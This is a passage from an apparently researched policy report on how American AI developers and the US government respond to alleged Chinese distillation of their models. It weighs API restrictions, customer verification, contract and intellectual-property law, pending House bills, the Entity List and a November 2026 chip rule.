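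The committees also describe break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October 2026, reportedly carried out with a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The case shows that attackers use such models, but not that DeepSeek got the relevant skill from an American model or that that model's refusals would have stopped the attacks.

### From an open API to no release

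A provider worried about copying can restrict access in several ways, each with its own cost.

| Option | Protection against copying | Lost revenue | Outside research | Effect on competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open API | Weak | None | Easy | Rivals can copy, but customers have little reason to leave |
| Verified customers | Moderate | Some | Slower, especially for students | Some customers move to models with fewer checks |
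| Own products only | Moderate | Most sales to software developers | Hard to run large, controlled tests | Rivals take over the API business |
| No release | Strong | All direct sales | None without a special arrangement | Rivals sell the best available model |

Interconnects predicts that no leading developer will give up its API soon, because so many customers depend on API access. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American companies are adopting Chinese models with published weights because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. A provider that closes its API to prevent copying would therefore send customers to the companies it accuses of copying.

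Verifying customers makes copying more conspicuous. If checks had limited the alleged Alibaba campaign to 100 accounts, each would have needed to send almost 7,000 requests a day, instead of 27, to finish in six weeks. At 27 requests a day each, the 100 accounts would have taken 29 years.

Checks by the developer alone leave large gaps, because the developer often doesn't deal with the customer directly. CNAS explains that when customers use Claude through Amazon's cloud, their requests go to Amazon, which promises not to share the prompts or answers with the model's developer. Routing services such as OpenRouter, which pass requests to many companies' models, can present their own credentials in place of the user's. OpenRouter has a setting that selects only models whose developers permit distillation, but users choose whether to switch it on.

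CNAS proposes that developers, cloud providers and routing services exchange digital fingerprints of suspicious prompts, so that they can recognise a copying campaign spread across several companies without revealing what customers wrote. Companies hesitate because they are unsure whether competition law and the Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law, allow this exchange. CNAS wants the government to issue guidance saying that both laws allow it.

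A provider could also offer a model only through its own products, such as a chat app or a coding tool. Lambert expects developers to do this if they come to see copying as an extreme risk. This would give them more control over how people use the model, but people can still collect answers from an app. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. Lambert notes that Anthropic did not say whether the 16 million exchanges it reported came through the API, the chat app or Claude Code. The restriction would hurt outside researchers more than determined copiers. A fair test of a model needs thousands of identical, automated requests, and a product may add hidden instructions or change from week to week.

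If a developer doesn't release a model at all, outsiders can't collect its answers. The developer can still profit from the model indirectly by using it to generate training data for the models it sells, as leading companies already do. Those models then contain some of the internal model's skill, which outsiders can copy.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Five months later, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits at a comparable level. The agencies, which call Zhipu Z.AI, say it had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by the middle of the year. Zhipu may have caught up by copying models on general sale, through its own research, or both. In any of these cases, restricting Mythos Preview alone could only have delayed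 the spread of the skill. A five-month delay may still be valuable if the selected organisations use it to repair their software.

### Contracts and intellectual property

Terms that forbid customers from building competing models are several years old. Lambert recalls that academics and small developers worried about them in 2022 and 2023, but that the worry faded in 2024 and no provider had taken action against a smaller model builder. A contract binds only the customer who accepted it. If a reseller in another country opened the account under a false name, the provider may have nobody it can practically sue. Anthropic had announced no lawsuits when Lichtenberg wrote about its accusations in February.

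Intellectual property law may not help much either. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* calls it a novel question whether answers extracted in bulk can count as trade secrets. A provider sends these answers to any customer who pays, which makes them hard to call secret. Hidden reasoning seems a better candidate, because the provider tries to keep it secret.

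Just Security thinks the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers, more directly fits campaigns that relied on fraudulent credentials. CNAS says that using such credentials may also amount to wire fraud. These offences concern how someone got access, so a customer who signs up honestly, pays the bill and trains a competing model may have broken only a contract. Prosecutors would struggle to bring anyone in China to court under any of these laws.

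There is some precedent for suing intermediaries. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to its OpenAI models. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom, so such a case can require a lot of international cooperation. Customers had used the service to generate non-consensual sexual images, so the case did not test whether copying a skill is illegal.

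Critics accuse the American companies of hypocrisy because they trained their own models on other people's work, often without permission. In 2025 Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over about 500,000 books, and Lichtenberg found the online reaction to Anthropic's complaint "notably skeptical". The objection is strongest against the idea that a company owns whatever others can learn from its model's text. It is weaker against complaints about false identities, and it doesn't address the concern that a copy could help someone attack a bank.

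### US action by late 2026

In a memorandum of 23 April 2026, known as NSTM-4, the White House said that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models. It promised to help companies defend themselves and to hold the copiers accountable.

The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), which would direct the government to identify and punish foreign copiers. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) describes several objections. The bill defines an attack largely by breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time. A provider could in effect widen a federal offence by rewriting its terms. Critics would prefer the law to require deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction.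 They also want a published summary of the evidence for each entry on the public list of attackers that the bill would create, since the government might otherwise rely on what AI companies disclose. Finally, they ask for explicit protection for safety research and open models.

The bill had apparently not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the government to pass it. 新智元 reports that OpenAI called for legislation and stronger export controls the same month.

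In October, a Republican and a Democrat in the House introduced a milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would have NIST, the US standards agency, write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026) notes in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among developers. That distinction may be the most useful part, because the same code can serve both purposes. The standards would help smaller providers that lack their own detection teams, but they would not punish anyone, because they are voluntary and address only defence.

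The government's usual tool against foreign technology companies is the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may export to the companies on it. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025 for its role in military modernisation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had not listed any company over distillation as of October 2026.

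Adding a company to the Entity List might not cut it off from a model. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the list, doesn't currently treat answers from an API as something its export rules control. CNAS therefore wants the president to declare a national emergency over distillation, which would allow a direct ban on selling AI services to named companies. It would impose full financial sanctions on the resellers first, and on Chinese developers only if they continued. Just Security also recommends gradual pressure, but would begin by adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List. It warns that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals.

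The most concrete new rule, which BIS (2026) announced in November 2026, is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting round chip restrictions by using data centres in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China.

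This rule covers rented processors, not prompts sent to a model. It could still limit large-scale copying, because a company needs processors to train on the billions of tokens it has collected, and many more for reinforcement learning. Lambert thinks restricting chips would have far more effect than trying to stop distillation. But restricting chips would do little to stop someone from copying a single skill into a small model. Li and colleagues needed one machine with four graphics processors to do this.
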